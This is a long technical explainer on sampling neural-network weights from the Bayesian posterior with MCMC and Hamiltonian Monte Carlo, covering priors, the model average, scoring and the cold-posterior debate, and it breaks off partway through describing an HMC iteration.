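# Sampling Neural-Network Weights from the Bayesian Posterior with MCMC Instead of Training by Gradient Descent

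## How sampling weights differs from training them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent, the usual way to set them, starts from random values and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error on a set of training examples. It ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian statistician instead treats the weights as unknown quantities and works out how probable each possible setting is, given the examples. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw random samples from complicated probability distributions, can then supply hundreds or thousands of plausible settings. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from the networks with these settings.

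The idea dates from the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, estimated error bars for a network's weights and outputs by approximating the distribution over weights as a Gaussian near its peak. Neal's Toronto doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994, usually cited as 1995), sampled from the distribution instead. Neal had first tried this in a 1992 technical report, using hybrid Monte Carlo, now called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

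Most practitioners kept using gradient descent, largely because sampling required so much computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) that a single sample for a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Sommer and Rügamer argue in *Position* (2026) that sampling from a good starting point now takes roughly as long as the training that found that point.

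### Training as a search for the most probable weights

Take a network with one hidden layer. From the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_p$ it computes hidden units $h_j$, and from those it computes outputs $o_k$:

$$h_j = F\Big(a_j + \sum_i u_{ji}x_i\Big), \qquad o_k = b_k + \sum_j v_{kj}h_j .$$

$F$ is a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent. Deeper networks repeat the first formula for each additional layer. The vector $w$ contains all the numbers $a, b, u, v$, which are all called "weights" here. A network can have very many weights. Neal (2022), in the seminar talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reported sampling a network with 239,370 of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

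To classify, the network turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p(y=k\mid x,w)=e^{o_k}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$. The likelihood is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to all the training labels together. If the $n$ examples are independent, it is a product:

$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

Bayesian inference also needs a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data come in. A common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, centred on zero with variance $1/\alpha$. Multiply prior by likelihood, take the logarithm and flip the sign, and the result is

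$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, and the squared term is weight decay, the penalty that practitioners add to keep weights small. Miani (2026) gives the same identity for a wider class of losses in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*. The weights that minimise $L$ also maximise prior times likelihood, so ordinary training with weight decay searches for the single most probable weight setting under a Gaussian prior.

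The penalty used in training can be converted into a prior on the weights. Training code usually averages the cross-entropy over the $n$ examples, whereas $L$ sums it, so a penalty of $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the average corresponds to $\alpha=n\lambda$. With 50,000 images and $\lambda=0.0005$, $\alpha$ is 25, which gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 0.2.

Training only approximates the search for the most probable weights, because the loss has many local minima, gradient descent settles near one of them, and practitioners often stop early on purpose. But even a perfect search would return a point unlike typical draws from the distribution. Under the prior alone, with standard deviation 1 for each weight, the most probable network has every weight at zero. A random draw of 239,370 such weights, however, lands about 489 units from zero (the square root of the number of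 weights), and almost never more than two or three units nearer or farther. The density is highest at zero, but there is so little volume around it that practically no draws fall there. The same effect separates the trained network from typical draws from the posterior.

### The posterior and the model average

Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

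$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The numerator of Bayes' rule can be computed for any $w$ with one pass through the training data. The denominator, a normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, is infeasible to compute directly. For the network in Neal's talk, a grid with only ten values per weight would need $10^{239{,}370}$ evaluations.

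To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. This is the model average:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,w_s).$$

The right-hand side replaces the integral with an average over $S$ networks sampled from the posterior. Its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent samples. Each prediction requires $S$ runs of the network, compared with one for a trained network.

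Neal's thesis identified two features that distinguish the Bayesian approach: a prior that encodes background knowledge, and prediction by integrating over the posterior. Since weight decay already amounts to a Gaussian prior, most of the practical difference from ordinary training comes from the integration. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call this integration, or marginalisation, the key distinguishing property. They expect it to matter most in modern deep networks, where many different solutions are consistent with the data.

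Suppose three networks sampled from the posterior give the true class of one test image probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.02. Their average is 0.637, so the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, is 0.45. Scored separately, the networks have losses of 0.01, 0.11 and 3.91, with a mean of 1.34. The mean is higher because log loss is very large for a confident mistake, and averaging the probabilities first reduces the effect of that mistake.

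The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the networks' losses, because the negative logarithm is convex. This holds for any collection of networks, including those from a badly failed sampler, so an improvement from averaging is not evidence that the samples came from the posterior. A single network can still have a lower loss than the average. The first network alone would have scored 0.01 on this image, but without the label there was no way to know that it was better than the third.

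The spread among the three networks' predictions is also informative. If all three had predicted 0.637, the average would have been the same, but the uncertainty would have been of a different kind. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the right weights and shrinks as data accumulate. A standard way to divide them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the image has only two possible classes, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.66, while the three separate predictions have a mean entropy of 0.16. The difference, 0.50, is the part due to disagreement between the networks. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, since a different class of models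 or set of input features would divide the same variability differently.

### How a Markov chain draws from the posterior

The remaining problem is to draw the samples $w_s$ without knowing $p(D)$. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here a state is one complete setting of the weights, and a fixed random rule produces each setting from the one before. A distribution is stationary for the rule if applying the rule to a state drawn from it gives a new state with the same distribution. If the posterior is stationary and one state of the chain follows it, every later state does too. The average of a quantity along the chain then estimates its posterior average, as the lecture notes *Markov chain Monte Carlo* explain.

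A chain satisfies detailed balance for a distribution if, once its states follow that distribution, it moves from any $w$ to any $w'$ as often as it moves back. This is enough to make the distribution stationary. Ergodicity means, loosely, that the chain can reach all possible weights and does not fall into a fixed cycle. An ergodic chain has a unique stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point, though the theory puts no useful limit on how long that takes for a neural network. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (Chandra and Simmons, 2023) gives both conditions formally, along with code.

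The oldest way to build such a chain is the Metropolis rule, from 1953:

1. Add a little symmetric random noise to the current weights $w$ to get a proposal $w'$.
2. Compute the ratio $r=p(w'\mid D)/p(w\mid D)$.
3. Move to $w'$ with probability $\min(1,r)$. Otherwise stay at $w$, and count $w$ again as the next sample.

Write Bayes' rule into the ratio and $p(D)$ appears above and below the line, so it cancels:

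$$r=\frac{p(D\mid w')\,p(w')}{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}=e^{L(w)-L(w')}.$$

Sampling needs nothing beyond what is already available for training, and it uses the same loss $L$. The only change is the rule for moving the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill on $L$, while the Metropolis rule always accepts a downhill move and sometimes accepts an uphill one.

An example with only two weight settings, A and B, shows why those occasional uphill moves happen in the right proportion. If prior times likelihood is 3 for A and 1 for B, the chain always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B one time in three. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends three quarters of its time at A and one quarter at B ($\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac14\times1$). Those fractions are exactly the posterior probabilities, and the chain doesn't need them computed in advance.

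The chance of accepting a proposal falls exponentially with the amount it raises $L$, which can make large problems difficult. A proposal that raises $L$ by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 10 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Because $L$ is a sum over all the training examples, a rise of 10 with 45,000 images is only about 0.0002 per image, so random changes to the weights must be tiny to have a reasonable chance of acceptance. Neal calls this random-walk version hopelessly slow for anything beyond toy networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo keeps the accept-or-reject step but uses gradients to propose distant points that still have a good chance of acceptance.

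Practitioners discard the early part of the chain (the burn-in) because it still depends on the starting point, and keep the rest. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) says the method's main attraction is that it is asymptotically exact, meaning that a chain run long enough gives the true posterior. However, successive states resemble one another, so a thousand of them may carry no more information than a handful of independent draws.

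### Scoring the predictions

Three measures recur in the experiments, and Izmailov and colleagues used all of them. Accuracy is the fraction of test examples for which the most probable class is the right one. Log predictive density is the average, over $N$ test examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the model average gives to the true label:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p(y_i\mid x_i,w_s)\Big).$$

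Higher values are better, and the image in the example above contributes $-0.45$. Some papers reverse the sign and report negative log-likelihood.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Test predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average of the bins' gaps between mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If a bin holds 200 predictions with a mean confidence of 95% and 160 of them (80%) are right, its gap is 15 percentage points.

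None of these measures is sufficient alone. Accuracy ignores the probabilities. Calibration error can be zero for a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart, such as one that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%. Log predictive density reflects both accuracy and calibration, which makes it the most informative of the three here, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it. In the three-network example, one network accounted for 3.91 of a total loss of 4.03.

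### Deep ensembles and other alternatives

A deep ensemble averages predictions without a Markov chain. Gradient descent trains several networks, often five or ten, separately from different random starts, and their predicted probabilities are then averaged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) as a deliberately non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty, and it has become the baseline for samplers to beat. Comparing a sampler with one trained network would be too easy a test, since the convexity argument favours any average.

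Researchers disagree about how far a deep ensemble differs from posterior sampling. Wilson and Izmailov regard it as an effective approximation to the Bayesian average because members from different starts end in different regions of weight space. Sommer and Rügamer argue that it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Each member is near one peak and gives no information about the spread around that peak, and all members count equally. If one region of weights holds 90% of the posterior probability, a converged sampler spends 90% of its time there, while the share of ensemble members in that region depends on how many random starts lead to it.

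Some Bayesian approximations take less compute than MCMC and need no sampling run. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss there. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In the regression and image benchmarks of *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), sampling gave better predictions and better uncertainty estimates than such approximations.

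### Uncertainty, overfitting and convergence

A network trained by gradient descent already gives probabilities through its softmax output, but these don't account for other weight settings that fit the data about as well. Sampling includes those settings, so it should help most where data are scarce or the test input is unusual, and its advantage should shrink as more data narrow the range of plausible weights. Whether experiments show this advantage, and whether it holds up against deep ensembles, are separate questions.

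A large network can fit the noise in its training labels, and people who train by gradient descent guard against this with weight decay, early stopping and held-out validation data. In his talk, Neal says that a Bayesian with a good model and prior should not have a problem with overfitting, however little data there is. In his thesis, he found that large networks gave good results on small data sets, provided that the priors were designed to behave sensibly as the network grows, and concluded that one need not limit a network's size to suit the amount of data. The argument depends heavily on the model and prior being good, which is hard to check when nobody can interpret the network's individual weights.

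Convergence means different things in the two methods. Gradient descent has converged when the loss stops falling, whereas a sampler's loss should stay above the minimum. If the posterior were Gaussian, $L$ would hover above its lowest value by about half the number of weights, or roughly 120,000 for the CIFAR-10 network in Neal's talk, and a flat loss curve would be little evidence that the chain had covered the whole distribution. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks on a realistic budget. Good predictions don't require covering all of weight space, though. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of only 16 units has some 21 trillion equivalent arrangements, and a chain can stay in one of them without harming its predictions. The usual diagnostic, R-hat, which compares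 the variation between chains with the variation within them, can therefore be bad for the weights and good for the predictions of the same run.

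## Choosing the prior, the likelihood and the temperature

Sampling requires a loss $L(w)$, which is set by choosing a likelihood, a prior over the weights, and a temperature, which is 1 under Bayes' rule. Gradient descent needs similar choices, which people make by comparing validation scores. In sampling, these choices also define the distribution that the chain should draw from, so running the chain longer cannot correct a bad choice.

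### A likelihood that treats each example separately

Each factor $p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ in the likelihood may depend only on its own example and the weights. Two standard ingredients of image classifiers break this condition.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over the current minibatch. The probability the network gives to "dog" for one photograph then depends on which other photographs are in the batch, so there is no single $p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ to put into the likelihood product. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses using only the image being processed.

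Data augmentation randomly alters each image at every pass, for example by mirroring or slightly shifting it. Computing $L(w)$ twice at the same weights then gives two different values, which undermines an accept-or-reject step that compares exact values of $L$. Averaging over the alterations removes the randomness, but the result depends on whether one averages probabilities or log-probabilities. Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on one crop of an image and (0.4, 0.6) on another. Averaging the probabilities gives (0.65, 0.35), a proper distribution. Ordinary training averages the log-probabilities, which amounts to taking the geometric means, 0.60 and 0.24. These add up to 0.84, so they do not form a probability distribution.

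Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that such a pseudo-likelihood gives the same posterior as a proper likelihood combined with a different prior. They concede that the result is in a sense vacuous, because reweighting the prior can produce any posterior. Izmailov and colleagues avoided the problem by training without augmentation.

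They also replaced the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with the smooth Swish function. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a smooth trajectory, and they found that a smooth loss surface raised the share of proposals accepted without hurting the network's performance. The change does not affect whether the likelihood is valid.

### Gaussian priors and the functions they produce

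Nobody has direct beliefs about individual weights, so a prior on weights is useful because it implies a prior on functions, which you can inspect by drawing random weights and plotting what the network computes. Neal did this for a network with one input and 1,000 hidden tanh units. Raising the standard deviation of the input-to-hidden weights from 1 to 5 made the functions "wigglier". A unit computing $\tanh(a+ux)$ switches from $-1$ to $1$ over a distance of roughly $1/u$, so large weights give abrupt steps.

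The weights from the hidden units to the output need different treatment, because many of them add up. With $N$ hidden units, independent zero-mean priors and standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_v$ for the bias and the output weights, the variance of the output at a given input is

$$\operatorname{Var}(o)=\sigma_b^2+N\,\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb E[h^2].$$

If $\sigma_v$ stays fixed, a network with 10,000 units produces outputs about ten times as large as one with 100. Neal avoided this by setting $\sigma_v=\omega/\sqrt N$ for some constant $\omega$, which keeps the output variance the same at every width. As $N$ grows, the central limit theorem then makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. In this limit the prior over functions is a Gaussian process, so one can do the inference directly with matrix operations and no network.

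Gaussian priors also have a weakness in Neal's limit, as *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) notes. Each output weight shrinks towards zero, so no single hidden unit matters, and the network cannot represent a "hidden feature" that one unit has picked out of the data. Neal's alternative is a heavy-tailed prior, such as a Cauchy distribution with scale proportional to $1/N$. Most weights still shrink, but a few stay large however wide the network is. A milder change to the Gaussian prior is to make its variance random. The same paper cites a proof that if the variances of the last layer and of the observation noise follow inverse-gamma distributions, the posterior of a very wide network approaches a Student-t process, a heavier-tailed relative of the Gaussian process.

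Experiments on deep networks have often ignored the scaling. Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, the same standard normal prior, as earlier work had done. When they drew networks from this prior and ran them on CIFAR-10 images, each network gave high probability to a few classes, and to the same ones for every image. Shrinking the variance with the number of inputs to each unit did not fix this. They called the prior poor, which is a fair description of the functions it produces, but the experiment does not show how much of the problem remains after conditioning on 50,000 labelled images.

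### Scales that the data determine

People usually choose the strength of weight decay by trial on held-out data, and Izmailov and colleagues chose their prior variances the same way: 1/5 for the CIFAR images and 1/40 for IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a network must label as positive or negative. A fuller Bayesian treatment makes the scale another unknown with a prior of its own, called a hyperprior. For $d$ weights sharing a standard deviation $\sigma$, the sampler then targets

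$$p(w,\sigma\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\;\sigma^{-d}e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\;p(\sigma).$$

The factor $\sigma^{-d}$ could be ignored while $\sigma$ was fixed, but it matters once $\sigma$ is sampled, because without it a larger $\sigma$ would always fit the weights better. Neal recommends a hyperprior spanning a few orders of magnitude, and updates the scales in separate Gibbs sampling steps.

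Different groups of weights can also have their own scales. In automatic relevance determination, each input has its own scale $\sigma_i$ for the weights leaving it. If the inferred $\sigma_i$ is small, that input has little effect on the network's output. Neal used a version of this method to predict biological responses to molecules from 1,776 features, which fell into six visibly different groups. Some scales controlled the relevance of inputs within a group, and others controlled the relevance of each group. In principle this makes a validation set unnecessary, though Neal advises keeping one.

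*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) describes priors that divide variance among the weights into each unit. Weight $k$ into unit $j$ has variance $\tau^2\lambda_j^2\xi_{jk}$, where $\tau$ is common to a layer, $\lambda_j$ belongs to the unit, and the shares $\xi_{jk}$ add up to 1 across the unit's inputs. For fixed $\tau$ and $\lambda_j$, one weight's variance can therefore grow only if another's shrinks. When the shares are forced to be equal, the prior reduces to a form of the horseshoe, which pushes most weights close to zero but lets a few stay large. In the experiments the new priors gave competitive predictions with far fewer effective parameters, and their advantages were clearest on moderately small data sets with correlated inputs. The practical gain is mostly that the networks can be pruned. Heavy-tailed scales slow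 the sampler and can make it numerically unstable, so Arnstad and colleagues cap them.

### How much the prior changes the predictions

Izmailov and colleagues tested the prior's scale with HMC, using one chain of 40 samples per setting. On CIFAR-10 they varied the prior variance from 1/40 to 1, and on IMDB from 1/160 to 1. Very small variances hurt, since they act like excessive weight decay, but there was a wide range of good values, and every setting beat a network trained by gradient descent. They then compared three families of prior on IMDB, with 80 samples from one chain for each:

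| Prior on the weights | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior does slightly better on all three measures, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. With 25,000 test reviews, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, and each row comes from a single chain. The similarity of the rows is more informative. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture influences which functions are plausible much more than the weight prior does.

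Izmailov and colleagues guessed that the prior's scale matters so little because a large variance already favours very confident networks, and raising it further changes nothing. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, measured the confidence of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found otherwise. The scale exactly determined the confidence of networks drawn from the prior, but had almost no effect on the confidence of networks drawn from the posterior. At a temperature of 1, all the posteriors had low confidence.

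The shape of the prior had a larger effect in other experiments. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) trained networks by gradient descent without weight decay and examined the resulting weights. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated. The researchers then built priors with these features. In the convolutional prior, two weights at distance $d$ within a filter had correlation $e^{-d}$, or 0.37 for adjacent positions.

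The experiments used stochastic-gradient MCMC, with minibatch gradients and no accept-or-reject step, and ran five chains of 2,700 epochs per setting. On MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing images, heavy-tailed priors gave fully connected networks lower test error and better log predictive density than Gaussian priors at a temperature of 1. Calibration improved on one data set and worsened on the other. Correlated priors improved the ResNet-20's classification of CIFAR-10 images. The choice of prior is based on gradient descent, so the approach works best where gradient descent already works well.

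Recent theory is more favourable to the plain Gaussian prior. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Among such equivalent settings, a Gaussian prior favours those where the incoming and outgoing weights are similar in size. If two weights must have a product of 1, the pair (1, 1) has a penalty $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ of 1, whereas (10, 0.1) has a penalty of about 50.

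*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* also explains why the posterior of an individual weight in a large network can look like its prior. Consider $M$ hidden units that together compute $\beta x$, where $\beta=\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. The data fix only the sum, so by symmetry the two weights of each unit have a covariance of $\beta/M$. With 1,000 units and $\beta=1$, that is 0.001, and each weight is distributed almost exactly as under the prior. Sampling runs with up to 10,000 chains showed the same pattern in the middle layers of deeper networks, although the weights were still correlated in intricate ways. A histogram of one weight that matches the prior is therefore not evidence that the data had no effect on the network.

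Sommer and Rügamer think such results, and the strong scores of recent samplers that use simple Gaussian priors, are reason enough to keep those priors. On present evidence, this seems right for large convolutional networks. The case for heavier-tailed priors is strongest for fully connected networks, or when the goal is a sparse network.

### What a temperature below 1 does

Tempering raises the whole posterior to the power $1/T$:

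$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}\;\propto\;e^{-L(w)/T}.$$

At $T=0.1$ the posterior is raised to the power 10. Each factor $p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ then appears ten times, as if the data set held ten copies of each example. The prior is also raised to the tenth power, which for a Gaussian divides the variance by ten, so a prior standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.063.

Suppose one network gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8. Under Bayes' rule, where $T=1$, that image favours the first network by a factor of 1.125. At $T=0.1$ the factor is $1.125^{10}$, or about 3.2. A Metropolis proposal that raises $L$ by 1 at $T=0.1$ is as unlikely to be accepted as one that raises it by 10 at $T=1$. If the posterior were Gaussian, $L$ would on average exceed its minimum by a tenth as much as at $T=1$. Lowering the temperature therefore moves the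 method from Bayesian averaging toward conventional training. As $T$ approaches zero, the sampler's noise vanishes, stochastic-gradient MCMC becomes ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and samples from separate starts form a deep ensemble.

A posterior with $T<1$ is called cold, and it has no straightforward Bayesian interpretation in classification. Class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.028 and 0.000006 when raised to the tenth power, so they no longer sum to 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a valid likelihood, but a different one, because the rescaling factor depends on the weights. Wenzel and colleagues raised this objection to Wilson and Izmailov's description of a cold posterior as the ordinary posterior of a model with a modified likelihood.

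Regression with Gaussian noise has no such difficulty, because a Gaussian likelihood raised to the tenth power is a Gaussian with a tenth of the noise variance. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that in Gaussian-process regression every positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under a modified prior.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

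If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler works, $T=1$ should predict best on average. In 2020, however, Wenzel and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with stochastic-gradient MCMC for 1,500 epochs, averaged the predictions of 27 networks, and found that at $T=1$ the average predicted worse than a single network trained by gradient descent. It predicted better at temperatures from about 0.1 down to 0.0001. A second network, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers, did best on IMDB at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors ($T<1$), in at least one case because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

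The benefit of $T<1$ might come from the sampler, with cooling merely compensating for minibatch noise, which acts as extra heat. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on data generated from small networks whose weights came from the prior, which guarantees that $T=1$ is optimal on average. Both their sampler and HMC performed best at $T=1$, and their results agreed closely. These networks had at most three layers of ten units, so the test is weak evidence about a ResNet. On the real tasks, $T<1$ stayed best at every batch size they tried, and diagnostics of the simulated motion looked normal.

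They also suspected the prior. Changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect, and larger fully connected networks did best at colder temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues later found that heavy-tailed priors removed or even reversed the effect in fully connected networks, which supports the suspicion for those networks. In ResNets, their correlated priors improved predictions but slightly increased the effect.

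Data augmentation turned out to matter most on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues ran the code that Wenzel and colleagues had released, switching augmentation and the type of normalisation separately. Cross-entropy here is the negative of the log predictive density, so lower is better:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
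|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | on | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | on | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | off | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | off | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling to $T=0.1$ raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three without, whichever normalisation the network used. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar check with neither batch normalisation nor augmentation. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T=0.019$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, and the cross-entropies were practically equal. They judged the result slightly inconclusive, while Izmailov and colleagues cite it as evidence that $T=1$ is close to optimal. These small differences favour the second reading.

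The IMDB result was harder to explain, because that network used neither batch normalisation nor augmentation. But Izmailov and colleagues ran the released code with its default settings and got an accuracy of 0.855 at $T=1$, against 0.81 in the original paper. They also ran HMC on IMDB at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log predictive density. Each temperature had only a single chain of 40 samples, but the result agrees with their longer runs, in which HMC at $T=1$ beat deep ensembles.

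Data augmentation can produce the cold posterior effect by undercounting the data, an explanation that Marek and colleagues credit to Kapoor and colleagues (2022). Suppose sampling uses ten altered versions of each image. The code still counts the image as one example, so each version contributes only a tenth of an example's evidence. That softens the likelihood, and the network underfits. Setting $T=0.1$ gives each version full weight. But ten crops of one photograph are not independent, so the right correction factor presumably lies between 1 and 10, and in practice people tune it. Wenzel and colleagues had concluded from their own analysis that the size of the data set should not be adjusted for augmentation at all.

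Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) offers another explanation for the effect, the curation of benchmarks. Data sets such as CIFAR-10 keep only images whose labels are clear, often because several people agreed on them. If each of ten people independently chooses a given class with probability $p$, they all choose it with probability $p^{10}$, which is the likelihood at $T=0.1$. The remaining probability covers disagreement, and images on which people would have disagreed never entered the data set. Adlam and colleagues similarly argue that standard priors assume much more label noise than these benchmarks contain, and that relabelling an existing image would teach one very little.

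The CIFAR-10 labels are equally clean whether or not the training code augments the images, but in the table above cooling helps only when it does. Curation therefore cannot be the main cause there. Augmentation doesn't account for everything either. Marek and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the cold-posterior effect persisted under a principled form of augmentation, and work by Noci and colleagues in which it grew as the data set shrank, as expected if the prior is bad. They also cite a proof that the ordinary posterior underfits whenever the effect occurs, so several causes of underfitting could produce it. Sommer and Rügamer, who cite Bachmann and colleagues (2022), attribute much of the effect to interactions with augmentation and to the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than to a flaw in the posterior itself.

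Removing augmentation restores agreement with the theory but lowers accuracy. The best accuracy in the table, 91.12%, comes from combining augmentation with $T=0.1$, and is about four points above the best result at $T=1$ without augmentation. A user who cares only about accuracy on such images has good reason to use both, and to tune $T$ on validation data, like weight decay. The spread among the sampled networks then no longer measures uncertainty under the stated model. Cooling can also help when the test images are corrupted, but that is a separate problem from the one in this dispute.

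### Replacing the temperature with a prior

Marek and colleagues asked whether a valid prior could have the same effect as a cold temperature. Since rescaling a Gaussian prior on the weights does not make the posterior more confident, they put a prior on the network's predictions for the training images. The natural choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose log density is, up to a constant, $(\alpha-1)\sum_k\log p_k$ for class probabilities $p_k$. With $\alpha<1$ it favours predictions in which some classes have tiny probabilities. But the density grows without limit as any $p_k$ approaches zero, so using it directly as a prior on the weights does not give a valid posterior. Kapoor and colleagues had worked around this problem with an approximation that, as Marek and colleagues showed, also changes the likelihood.

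Their own version, called DirClip, stops the growth at a floor $v$, such as $-10$:

$$\log p(\hat y)=(\alpha-1)\sum_k\max(\log p_k,\,v)+\text{constant}.$$

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation and $T=1$, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 raised the ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior. This supports the view that the problem is underfitting and that tempering is one of several ways to fix it.

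With the DirClip prior, however, chains from random starting points collapsed to 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, when $\alpha$ was below 0.8. The prior's gradient pushes each prediction towards whichever class is already ahead, so the sampler had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly. The prior can also favour uncertain predictions over confident ones. With three classes and $\alpha=0.01$, a near-even split between two classes, with almost nothing on the third, has about 300 times the density of a 99% confident prediction.

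A second prior favors confident predictions directly. Its density includes a factor proportional to $(\max_k p_k)^{1/T-1}$ for each training image, which at $T=0.1$ is the ninth power of the largest class probability. When the network's top class is correct, multiplying by the ordinary likelihood gives $p^9\times p=p^{10}$, the cold likelihood. The two differ when the top class is wrong, and the prior then creates local peaks in which a gradient-based sampler gets stuck. Marek and colleagues could not sample from it, and they accept that cold posteriors, which are much easier to sample, remain the practical choice when the model is misspecified.

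## Running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network

Given a loss $L(w)$, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can sample weights with probability density proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth devised it in 1987 for simulations in particle physics. Neal's work on neural networks introduced it to statisticians.

### One iteration of the algorithm

HMC treats the weights as the position of an object that slides without friction over a landscape whose height is $L(w)$. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares this object to a puck. The puck speeds up going downhill and slows going uphill, and its momentum can carry it over a rise that would stop gradient descent.

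Each weight $w_i$ gets a momentum $p_i$ and a mass $m_i$, which is usually 1. The total energy, or Hamiltonian, is the potential energy plus the kinetic energy:

$$H(w,p)=L(w)+\sum_i\frac{p_i^2}{2m_i}.$$

The potential energy is the loss, so the density $e^{-H}$ is, up to a constant, the product of the posterior and a Gaussian distribution for the momentum. Sampling pairs $(w,p)$ from this density and discarding $p$ therefore gives weights sampled from the posterior.

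Each iteration has three parts:

1. Draw a fresh momentum for every weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $m_i$.
2. Simulate the sliding motion with many leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$. One leapfrog step consists of

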